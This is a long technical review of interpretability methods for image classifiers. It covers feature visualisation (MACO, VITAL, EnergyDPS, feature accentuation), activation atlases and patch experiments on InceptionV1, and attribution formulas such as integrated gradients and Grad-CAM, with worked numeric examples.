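| Class logit | logit_c | Whatever raises the score for class c |
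| Class probability | p_c | Whatever raises class c above its rivals |

Maximising the probability that the classifier reports for a class may not produce a picture of that class. The probability depends only on differences between logits, so the program can increase it by lowering the other logits instead of raising the target's. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, the boat logit is 2 and all the others are 0. The probability of a boat is then 0.7%. To bring it to 90%, the program can either raise the boat logit to 9.1 or leave it at 2 and lower all the others to −7.1. In the second case, the picture may contain nothing that resembles a boat.

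Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising logits than by maximising softmax probabilities. The standard explanation is that an image can raise a class's softmax probability just by looking unlike the other classes. They also mention that softmax may simply make the optimisation harder, and they didn't settle the question. They found that the problem goes away with a strong generator network, probably because the generator can't easily produce an image that is merely unlike everything else.

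Maximising a logit also has a weakness, because a term shared by all the logits affects the picture without affecting the classification. For example, if every logit included the same extra term that grows with contrast, the network would classify photographs the same way, but a picture made by maximising its boat logit would have more contrast. Maximising the difference between two logits would cancel the term.

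Zhu and Cangelosi used logits to compare four ImageNet classifiers. For the ladybug class, all four produced red and black spots. MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat the object many times, ResNet50V2 gave sharply separated shapes, and ViT-B/16 gave diffuse, abstract images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that transformers represent classes in a more distributed way. However, they judged the images by eye, and the difference may come from the method, which was developed on older convolutional networks.

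### MACO: fixing the frequencies

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found evidence for that second explanation. They used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each wave. The images had far more energy in the fast waves than photographs do, which wasn't the case for older networks such as VGG. The Fourier method slows the growth of fast waves, but in newer networks they still end up strong in the image.

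MACO builds the image from waves, each with a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. It fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases, so the image always has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the image can still show recognisable objects. MACO also needs only two random transformations, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. A transparency mask then fades out the areas that received little gradient during the optimisation.

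Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on three networks, using two scores for which lower is better. The plausibility score measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID is a standard measure of the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones.

| Network | Plausibility, MACO | Plausibility, Fourier | FID, MACO | FID, Fourier |
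|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 231 | 250 |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 242 | 258 |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 313 | 318 |

The gains in FID are small, but a third test gave clearer results. Six other classifiers assigned the MACO images to the intended class 48% to 97% of the time, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier images. This is good evidence that the images show the class, but weaker evidence that they show how one particular network recognises it, because an image of a quirk unique to that network would fail the test.

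A human study tested MACO and Fourier pictures with 174 participants after exclusions. Each person saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would activate a class logit more. MACO pictures roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no pictures, while Fourier pictures made no significant difference. All 19 logits belonged to ordinary classes such as peacock and broccoli, so recognising the object in the picture would have helped a lot, but intermediate neurons often have no such object.

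MACO can also produce a single image for several neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies the neurons that contribute to a prediction, then uses MACO to maximise the sum of their activations. The resulting image shows what supports the class, but not what each neuron contributed.

### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

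Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) noticed that computed images tend to repeat a pattern everywhere, so a channel fires at many positions, whereas in a photograph it usually fires at a few. Their method, *VITAL*, therefore adjusts the image until each channel in several layers has the same spread of activations as it has on a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation.

To compare two spreads, the program sorts them. Suppose a channel has activations of 7, 0, 9 and 8 at four positions of the computed image, and 0, 6, 1 and 0 on the reference. Sorted, these are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 0, 0, 1, 6. The program matches the largest with the largest and so on, so the targets for the four positions, in their original order, are 0, 0, 6 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference, here (49 + 0 + 9 + 49)/4 = 26.75. Reducing it keeps one strong response and suppresses the repeats.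 The pattern can still appear anywhere, because each position's target depends on how its activation ranks within the computed image.

The picture depends heavily on the choice of references. For an intermediate neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most, which again makes it hard to tell a pattern from whatever accompanies it. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. In one example, channels fired on both an animal's ear and the background, but only the ear was relevant to an ear detector. For a class logit, the references are random photographs of that class, and the main version of the method doesn't use relevance. The picture may therefore include things that are typical of the photographs but have little effect on the logit.

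Görgün and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks. They measured how often each network assigned a class picture to its intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same. The results for two of the networks are below.

| Method | ResNet50, same network | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, same network | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
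| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the logit and also uses statistics of the network's features. It can make images only for classes, and Görgün and colleagues could not use it on transformers. On the two networks where they ran both methods, DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8 on ResNet50), but CLIP recognised far fewer of its images.

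MACO's figures are surprisingly low. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images MACO made from ResNetV2, but in the test by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the images MACO made from ResNet50 itself. The networks differ slightly, and Fel and colleagues made images of 512 by 512 pixels, while Görgün and colleagues used a resolution of 224. Either MACO is very sensitive to its settings or one of the tests understated how well it works, so I would not read much into the exact size of VITAL's lead.

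In VITAL's human study, 58 participants rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of intermediate neurons fitted the photographs that activate those neurons, and described class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from the statistics of such photographs. The descriptions are more convincing because nobody had told the participants what to look for. Their median similarity to the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

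### EnergyDPS: a sample instead of a maximum

All the methods so far end with the most extreme image they can find, or with one built to resemble the photographs at the top of a ranking. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should instead be a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of the neuron or feature. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

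q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where β rises with the average activation required. An example shows how this differs from keeping every photograph above a cutoff.

| Activation | Share of all photographs | Share in q, with β = 1 | Share above a cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 55.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 21.6% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 22.9% | 5% |

Most photographs above the cutoff barely pass it, and moving the cutoff to 4 would replace nearly the whole set. The distribution q changes smoothly with β. At β = 2, 95% of it would come from the strongest group. If β kept rising, only the strongest kind of image would remain, which is where activation maximisation starts.

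Zhou, Luo and colleagues sample from q with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation on that estimate and nudges the image in that direction. EnergyDPS samples from q only approximately, because exact sampling would require a correction that can't be computed.

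EnergyDPS was tested on 100 features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a convolutional version of DINOv3. At similar activations (16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO), EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. The higher score is unsurprising because EnergyDPS uses a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, and it reveals little about the features.

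Four people and two AI models also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images shared a concept. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest score. The human scores average 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through an optimised text prompt. One person scored EnergyDPS and MACO almost the same, at 2.90 and 2.77. Nobody checked whether the shared concept was the one that activated the feature.

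The comparison also leaves out VITAL and doesn't cover a classifier's class logits. The appendix describes the MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly, which is not how MACO works, so the baseline may have been a weaker method under the same name.

### Starting from a photograph

An image of a neuron's preferred pattern may look nothing like the photograph someone wants to explain. Heat maps such as Grad-CAM apply to a particular photograph, but they show only where the evidence for a class is. If a heat map for "truck" highlights a curtain, the reader still has to guess what about the curtain resembles a truck.

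*Feature Accentuation* (2024) fills this gap by starting the optimisation from the photograph instead of from noise. Writing x₀ for the photograph and h for the activations of an early layer, the program maximises

a(x) − λ × ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

so that the pattern grows stronger while the image stays close to the original. It applies the same random crops and noise to both images.

Measuring the distance in an early layer rather than in pixels is important because a penalty on pixel distance permits faint patterns all over the image. Suppose two images are plain grey in slightly different shades, and a third has stripes of both shades. Pixel by pixel, the striped image is closer to either plain image than the plain images are to each other, although a person would pick the striped one as the odd one out. Early layers contain edge detectors, which respond strongly to faint stripes, so a penalty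 there confines the changes to the parts of the image that matter.

In a photograph of an iguana, the method turned the animal into an example of each class whose logit it raised. The method can also help explain mistakes. InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) misclassified a barber shop as a truck, and strengthening the truck logit turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck. In an archery photograph that the network labelled "chainsaw", the orange arrow tips resembled a chainsaw's handle and the grey shafts resembled its blade.

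The method can also add evidence for a class that nothing in the original photograph supported. When the target was "schoolbus", one of the logits that the iguana lowered most, the program drew a convincing school bus pattern onto the animal. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the pattern perfectly hardly changes, so the amount of change does not measure how much of the pattern was there. *Feature Accentuation* recommends covering the result with a mask that reveals only regions with strong attribution, scaled against many other photographs so that an image without the pattern can stay fully covered. With this mask, the method depends on the heat map that it was meant to improve on.

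An online experiment with almost 300 people tested these pictures on 50 channels of InceptionV1, using photographs unlike each channel's top example. Participants chose which of two new images would activate the channel more. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the top photograph and 58.4% with an accentuated image, a small advantage over the plain photograph.

Gu and colleagues edit the network's internal values instead of the pixels. They raise or lower one feature and use a decoder to turn the altered values back into an image. Raising the pale-tail feature turned the tail white, which ruled out pose and flight as explanations for the feature. Adding pairs of these images to the photographs with high and low activation improved the AI model's accuracy on the bird dataset from 73.0% to 74.8%, but slightly lowered it on ImageNet, from 76.9% to 76.2%. Gu and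 colleagues also checked whether their edits changed individual features in the intended direction, a minimum requirement for such images, and found that they did only 64.4% of the time.

### Faithful or natural

Every method involves a trade-off between how much of the picture the neuron determines and how much comes from photographs. Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on FlexiViT. When they dropped MACO's crops and noise, the logit its images reached rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class, with the plausibility score rising from 618 to 707 (higher is less plausible). Dropping the transformations from the Fourier method raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4 and also made the images less plausible.

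Plain noise can produce a high activation, so a high activation doesn't make a picture faithful. A faithful picture also has to leave out what the neuron doesn't respond to, and methods that draw on photographs make this harder. Suppose a channel responds to sails but not to water. Even when the activation is very high, a diffusion model will usually draw a sail with water beneath it, because photographs of sails look like that. A reader who finds that the channel raises the boat logit may conclude that the network recognises boats partly by the sea. A lightly regularised image is unlikely to include water unless water raises the activation.

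But a method that produces only natural-looking images may hide a pattern that a neuron relies on if no photograph would show that pattern in isolation. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for spurious features, which are patterns that raise a class score because they often accompany the object. Zhou, Luo and colleagues concede that a preference for natural images can miss evidence that the model uses. Someone who wants to know whether a class score depends on the background therefore has a good reason to accept a less natural image.

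## InceptionV1: which classes each pattern supports

A picture of a channel's preferred pattern doesn't show which classes the channel supports. Two projects added that information for InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. The first, from 2018, explained single photographs, and the second, from 2019, mapped a million activations at once. InceptionV1 has nine main layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b from input to output.

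### From a floppy ear to "Labrador retriever"

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows rows of channel pictures, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call semantic dictionaries. Each row shows the channels that fire at a chosen position in a photograph, ranked by activation. The display relies on the assumption that a channel's picture also describes what makes the channel fire on photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) later examined this assumption for the same network.

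A channel can come first in this ranking without affecting the prediction, as the ball detector does in the sheepdog photograph. To measure a channel's effect on each class, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiply its activation by the gradient for that class at every position and add up the results. This gives a list of the classes the channel supports in that photograph. The reader then sees the channel's picture, its top classes, and a heat map of its activations laid over the photograph.

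One example is a channel whose picture shows a floppy ear. According to Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Another display, for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Floppy ears help distinguish those two classes but are unlikely to help much in telling a Labrador from a beagle.

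The same calculation works between hidden layers. Clicking a channel shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supports most, so a reader can trace the ear back to simpler patterns.

### What the totals hide

The heat map shows where the channel fired, and the class list gives its total effect on each class. Suppose the ear channel fires equally strongly on the puppy's two ears and on a fold in a blanket, and these add 1.5, 1.5 and −1.0 to the Labrador logit. The reader sees three equally bright spots and a total of 2.0, but can't tell that the blanket lowered the logit.

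Summing over channels instead, as a class activation map does, hides which detector was responsible. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both kinds of total "extremely lossy". Keeping every term would avoid this loss, but mixed4d has 528 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, which gives 103,488 terms per class. As a compromise, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues use matrix factorisation to sort the activations into a few groups of channels and positions that tend to fire together. The groups are easier to read, but the program has to compute new ones for every image.

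They also have doubts about the attribution formula. InceptionV1 contains max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small window. If two neighbouring activations are 5.0 and 4.9, the gradient assigns all the credit to the first, and a tiny change in the image can shift it all to the second. They therefore divide the gradient in proportion to the activations when making their maps over positions, so each neighbour gets about half. This makes the maps less noisy, but they no longer show the network's exact gradient.

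More fundamentally, the credit for a joint effect can depend on the order in which we add its causes. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(ear + snout − 3), and both activations are 3. Starting from zero, adding the ear changes nothing, and then adding the snout raises the output to 3, so the snout gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the ear gets it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think this matters little between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they report only their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the pixels.

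Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this approximation by running the rest of the network on altered activations. They multiply each of the 528 channels in the same layer by a number between 0 and 1, and search for the smallest set of channels that keeps the class logit at least as high as before, which was 25 channels in one example.

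That makes it more plausible that a short list of pictures can explain a prediction. However, the search can also drop channels that lowered the logit. If the supporting channels add 30 and the opposing ones subtract 10, a subset that adds 20 matches the original logit but leaves out a third of the support and all of the opposition.

### A map of a million activations

An explanation of one photograph may not apply to the next. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore combined activations from many photographs into a single map of a layer, which they call an activation atlas. The procedure has five steps:

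1. Run a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each one, record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position away from the edges. This gives a million vectors, each with several hundred numbers.
2. Arrange the vectors on a plane with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
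4. Compute a picture of each average by regularised feature visualisation.
5. Compute each original vector's attribution to every class, average these attributions within the cell, and label the cell with the class that has the highest average.

Each cell therefore represents a combination of channels instead of a single neuron. Carter and colleagues chose combinations because the network rarely uses a neuron in isolation. The atlas links a pattern to classes, but it doesn't show which channels produce the pattern or how else they could combine.

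Picturing a combination requires a slightly different objective. Let v be the cell's average vector and h the activations that the computed image produces at one position. The usual objective is the dot product h · v, but an image can score well on it by strongly activating channels that have nothing to do with the cell. Carter and colleagues instead maximise

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n = (h · v) × cos(h, v)^n

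where cos(h, v) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and a larger n puts more weight on the angle. For example, suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for wheels, and a cell contains only fur, so v = (1, 0). An image with both patterns gives h = (4, 4), and an image with only fur gives h = (3, 0). The dot products are 4 and 3, so the usual objective prefers the image with wheels. The cosines are about 0.71 and 1, so with n = 2 the scores become 2 and 3, and the image with only fur wins.

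Carter and colleagues also found that rescaling the activations to even out their spread in different directions can improve the pictures, though they don't fully understand why.

The class labels often add information that a person could not guess from the pictures. One region of the atlas for mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, shows people. Very few ImageNet classes identify people, but the labels in this region include "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball", which people use, wear or play. The labels suggest that detecting people helps the network recognize these objects.

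The atlas depends on the sampled photographs, the layout program and the grid size. It can show only patterns that occur in those photographs, and a cell that is too large may average away an important pattern. Carter and colleagues also tried standard clustering methods, which group similar vectors directly, but judged the resulting pictures less interpretable. That judgement was subjective, and pictures that are easier to interpret aren't necessarily more accurate.

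### Why the class labels are less reliable in early layers

After mixed5b, only averaging over positions and a weighted sum remain before the logits. The gradient g of a class's logit is therefore the same for every photograph, and the average attribution in a cell is

mean(h_i · g) = mean(h_i) · g

where h_i is the i-th vector in the cell. The right-hand side is the attribution of the average vector, which is also the vector that the picture represents. So at this layer the label and the picture describe the same thing, and the attribution is exact.

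In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the rest of the photograph, so each vector has its own g_i. The attribution h_i · g_i is then only a linear approximation, and averaging it over photographs can cancel out large effects. Suppose a cell contains two patches of stripes from different photographs, each with an activation of 2. If the gradient of the zebra logit is 1.5 in one photograph and −1.4 in the other, the stripes contribute 3.0 and −2.8. The average is only 0.1, even though the stripes had a large effect in both photographs.

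Carter and colleagues found that average attributions in early layers are very small and that the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings. Some areas of mixed4c still have chaotic labels. A weak or strange label in these layers therefore shows only that the pattern has no consistent effect across photographs.

### Windows on fireboats and streetcars

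Carter and colleagues study one class by fading each cell according to how much it contributes to that class's logit. In mixed5b, a few areas stand out for "fireboat". In mixed4d, three layers earlier, the visible areas look more like components, with separate clusters of windows, cranes and water.

The windows strongly support "fireboat", but they support "streetcar" even more, so on their own they favour "streetcar" over "fireboat". Water and buildings separate the two classes better. Suppose windows add 1.0 to "fireboat" and 1.5 to "streetcar", while water adds 1.2 to "fireboat" and nothing to "streetcar". Windows alone then favour "streetcar" by 0.5, and adding water puts "fireboat" ahead by 0.7.

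Cells with a negative contribution are fully transparent in this display, so they look the same as cells with no effect. Carter and colleagues acknowledge they "cherry-picked these examples for brevity". The account of the fireboat is plausible, but it relies on the linear approximation, and they didn't test it by removing the windows or the water.

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park et al., 2019) criticises activation atlases for relying on random samples and ignoring the connections between layers. Its tool summarises a whole class as a diagram of InceptionV1's channels and the links between them. For "tench", a fish, the diagram includes a channel for hands holding fish, fed by channels for scales, people and fish. The paper concludes that the prediction depends on the hands. But the tool selects channels by how often they are among the most active, and links by how strongly one channel feeds the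 next. Neither measures the effect on the tench logit. The hands may just be common in the photographs, so the diagram is a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence that a channel supports the class.

### Patches that should change the class

Carter and colleagues also used atlases to predict the model's mistakes. They chose two similar classes, kept the activations with a large attribution to either, and arranged them from left to right by the difference between the two attributions. A pattern near either edge should favour one class over the other. If it does, pasting an object with that pattern into a photograph of the other class should change the prediction.

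In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side contained something round, shiny and metallic whose strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side contained a pattern whose top class was "baseball". They think one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In Google's announcement of the work, Carter (2019) notes that the shark atlas also shows water and triangular fins, as one would expect.

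A small baseball pasted into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The experiment with the snorkel photograph had a similar result. The detector supports "baseball" most, but the rest of the photograph also affects the logits, so "great white shark" can rank first while the baseball is small. The invented logits below illustrate this, with each unit of baseball adding 2 to "great white shark" and 3 to "baseball".

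| Class | No patch | Small baseball (1 unit) | Large baseball (6 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey whale | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Great white shark | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Baseball | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The ocean already gives "shark" a high logit, so a small increase is enough to raise it above "whale". The logit for "baseball" starts much lower, so it takes a large patch to make "baseball" the top class.

The third pair was "frying pan" and "wok", with noodles on the wok side of the plot. Noodles are a spurious feature because they often appear in woks. Baseballs don't accompany sharks, so the mistake involving those two must have another source, such as a shared detector. The noodle patch lowered the original class's score less than the other patches did. Carter and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the noodles being closer to the middle of the plot, where the difference in attribution is smaller.

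They tested ten patches for each pair on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted to change. The patches produced the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs. With the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph, this rose to about 1 in 2. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come merely from covering evidence for the original class.

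OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives a success rate of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some other patches. The noodles did about as well as the average patch. Their position near the middle of the plot was at most a rough guide to how often they would work.

The experiment is good evidence for some of the links between patterns and classes. People used the atlas to make surprising predictions about what would fool the network, and they were right much more often than expected if the atlas were meaningless. The baseball is particularly convincing because nobody would have thought to try one on a whale without the atlas.

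The pasting result is weaker evidence for the explanation of each link. A photograph of a baseball includes the ball's round shape and white surface as well as its stitching, so the result doesn't show which feature mattered. The cell also supported many other kinds of balls, although "baseball" ranked first. Pasting an object changes many activations at once, so the result doesn't prove that the effect passed through the detector in the atlas. Testing that would require changing the detector's activation directly.

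Random noise is also a limited control, because a network may react differently to any recognisable object than to noise. A later experiment on ResNet-50 makes it unlikely that just any object would work. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, pasted small photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other images. On average, the network gave the target class a probability of only 0.0024. However, Carter and colleagues had an easier task, because their pairs of classes were already similar.

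### Other classes and other networks

ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the patch experiment covered three of them. Carter and colleagues warn that not every comparison suggests a patch and that, for some of the pictures, pasting in a matching object has no effect. The success rate of 2 in 5 therefore applies to hand-selected patches, and the rate for an arbitrary cell is probably lower.

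Very similar classes may be especially difficult. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used feature visualisations to look for a patch that would make ResNet-50 mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and found nothing useful. The two classes share so many features that a picture of what supports one mostly just shows an elephant. Their method was inspired by the activation atlas but was not the same, so plotting the difference between the two attributions might have worked better.

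There is some evidence that the three original mistakes are not unique to InceptionV1. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for patches on ResNet-18. Their program computes artificial patches that fool the network. It then searches 265,457 natural images for ones that produce similar activations near the output, tests the 300 closest and keeps the best ten.

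The program found working patches for all three of Carter and colleagues' pairs and for six other pairs from earlier studies. In most of the nine cases, it found features similar to those people had identified. This suggests that some of the mistakes come from the training photographs or from how such networks generally learn. However, keeping the best ten of 300 candidates makes success much easier than it was for people who had only the atlas.

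The same program had little success with dissimilar classes. In 100 combinations of a clothing class and a traffic class, only one of 1,000 natural patches changed the network's classification of at least half of the photographs to the intended class. The patch test therefore works best for features that decide between two classes that already score high. A pattern may support a class and still fail this test because the other class's score is too much higher.

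None of these experiments tests whether a cell's picture matches its class label. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* for a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. They made an atlas of a middle layer and asked four pathologists to name the tissue in each picture. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

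With nine types of tissue, the pathologists agreed moderately well with one another (kappa 0.58), and the labels based on attribution agreed with them about as well. This is encouraging because the pathologists had only the pictures, while the labels came from activations and gradients. With eleven types of cancer, agreement among the pathologists fell to 0.11. They also found these cancers harder to tell apart in real images, so the pictures were not the only cause of the disagreement.

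Even good agreement would not prove that the network relies on the pictured pattern. For example, activations from images of fat tissue may produce a picture that looks like fat and raise the logit for fat, even though the logit depends on a detail the pathologists ignored. Gustav and colleagues therefore describe their images as exploratory summaries, not as causal explanations of the network's decisions.

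## ResNet-50: contribution maps with a sign

The links between patterns and classes in InceptionV1 rest mostly on one formula, activation times gradient. Other formulas can give a different contribution for the same neuron on the same photograph. Newer work on ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, averages many gradients instead of using one. It also maps where in a photograph a channel raises or lowers the class score.

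### Why the methods disagree

Suppose a logit equals ReLU(h − 1) and the activation h is 3, so the logit is 2. Activation times gradient gives a contribution of 3, but ablating the neuron to zero lowers the logit by only 2. As with ReLU(h − 3) earlier, the gradient formula gives the larger value. This is because it applies the slope at h = 3 to the whole range from h = 0, while the logit stays at 0 until h passes 1.

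Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value. As h goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the change in h, which is 3, gives 2, the same result as ablation.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use this function to show how large the overshoot can be. At h = 1.01 the logit is 0.01, but activation times gradient gives 1.01. (The paper prints an input just below 1, where the gradient is 0, but the example needs one just above 1.) The formula can also give too little credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − h), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At h = 2 the gradient is 0, so the neuron gets no credit, although the output would fall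 from 1 to 0 without it.

Integrated gradients and ablation always agree for a single neuron when they use the same baseline, because both equal the total change in the logit. They can differ when there are two neurons.

| Logit | Activations | Value of logit | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Ablation to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h − 1) | h = 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(a + b − 3) | a = b = 3 | 3 | 3 each | 1.5 each | 3 each |
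| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | a = b = 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 each |

The middle row is the detector from the previous section that needs both an ear and a snout. Removing either neuron reduces the logit to zero, so the two ablations add up to twice its value. In the last row, either neuron is enough alone, so removing just one changes nothing. Integrated gradients split the logit equally in both cases. Both sets of numbers are correct. Ablation measures how much the logit drops when one neuron is removed, while integrated gradients divide the total logit among the neurons. These quantities differ whenever neurons depend on one another or can substitute for one another.

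### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed their method for pixels. The route starts at a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and brightens it steadily into the photograph x. At a fraction α of the way, the image is x′ + α(x − x′). As the image brightens, every hidden activation h_j changes too, and so does the logit y. The contribution of neuron j adds up the effect of its changes along the route:

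C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j) × (dh_j/dα) dα

Dhamdhere and colleagues called this quantity conductance and wrote it as a sum over all pixels, which was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this sum simplifies to the form above. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the calculation also extends to a group of neurons or a sequence of neurons in successive layers.

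By the chain rule, the terms for all the neurons in a layer add up to dy/dα, the rate at which the logit changes along the route. Integrating both sides gives

Σ_j C_j = y(x) − y(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the boat logit is 1 on the black image and 12 on the photograph, the layer's contributions sum to 11. There is no separate term for the biases, unlike in the gazelle example, where the activation terms alone summed to a negative number. Completeness holds only if everything the later layers receive passes through this layer.

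A program approximates the integral in steps. It multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the last step, then adds up the results. For ReLU(h − 1), ten equal steps from 0 to 3 give 2.1 instead of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking the sum against the actual change in the output.

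A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual credits are right, since a method could satisfy completeness by crediting the entire change to one neuron picked at random. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore tested several formulas against ablation on GoogLeNet. For each formula, they took the ten highest-scoring channels in each of 100 photographs, removed them one at a time and recorded the drop in the top logit. The correlation between a channel's score and the drop was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone.

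The simpler formula did best on this test. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the test favours it, because removing one channel at a time is close to measuring a gradient. In another test, they trained small classifiers on only the five channels each method ranked highest for a set of classes. The classifiers reached 69% accuracy with channels chosen by conductance, 57% with those chosen by activation times gradient, and 47% with those chosen by activation.

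Shrikumar and colleagues removed many neurons at once from a digit classifier and predicted the combined effect from the neurons' credits. Integrated gradients did no better than the gradient formula. In the second layer, the error was 43% smaller with DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares activations with those on a baseline image. Integrated gradients have the better theory, but these experiments don't show that they better predict the effects of ablation.

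### What Grad-CAM discards

Many heat maps in the literature come from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built as a version of class activation mapping that works on networks without global average pooling. It replaces the weight from channel k to class c with the gradient averaged over all N positions:

g_kc = (1/N) Σ_xy ∂logit_c / ∂A_k(x,y)

map_c(x,y) = ReLU( Σ_k g_kc × A_k(x,y) )

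Both formulas lose information about sign. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 in two corners of a photograph, and the gradient is +1 in one corner and −1 in the other. Its contributions there are +2 and −2, but the average gradient is 0, so the channel disappears from the map. Summing over channels also cancels opposing contributions, so a position where one channel adds 3 and another subtracts 2.9 looks almost neutral. The ReLU then replaces every negative total with zero, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as one with no effect.

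Selvaraju and colleagues clip the negative values because they want to find the regions that support a class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other objects. Without clipping, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object and located it less accurately. This is a good reason to clip when finding an object, but not when accounting for a score.

They also suggest reversing the sign of the gradient before clipping to show the discarded regions. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal should increase the network's confidence in the class. It recovers the negative totals, but not the effects that had already cancelled out.

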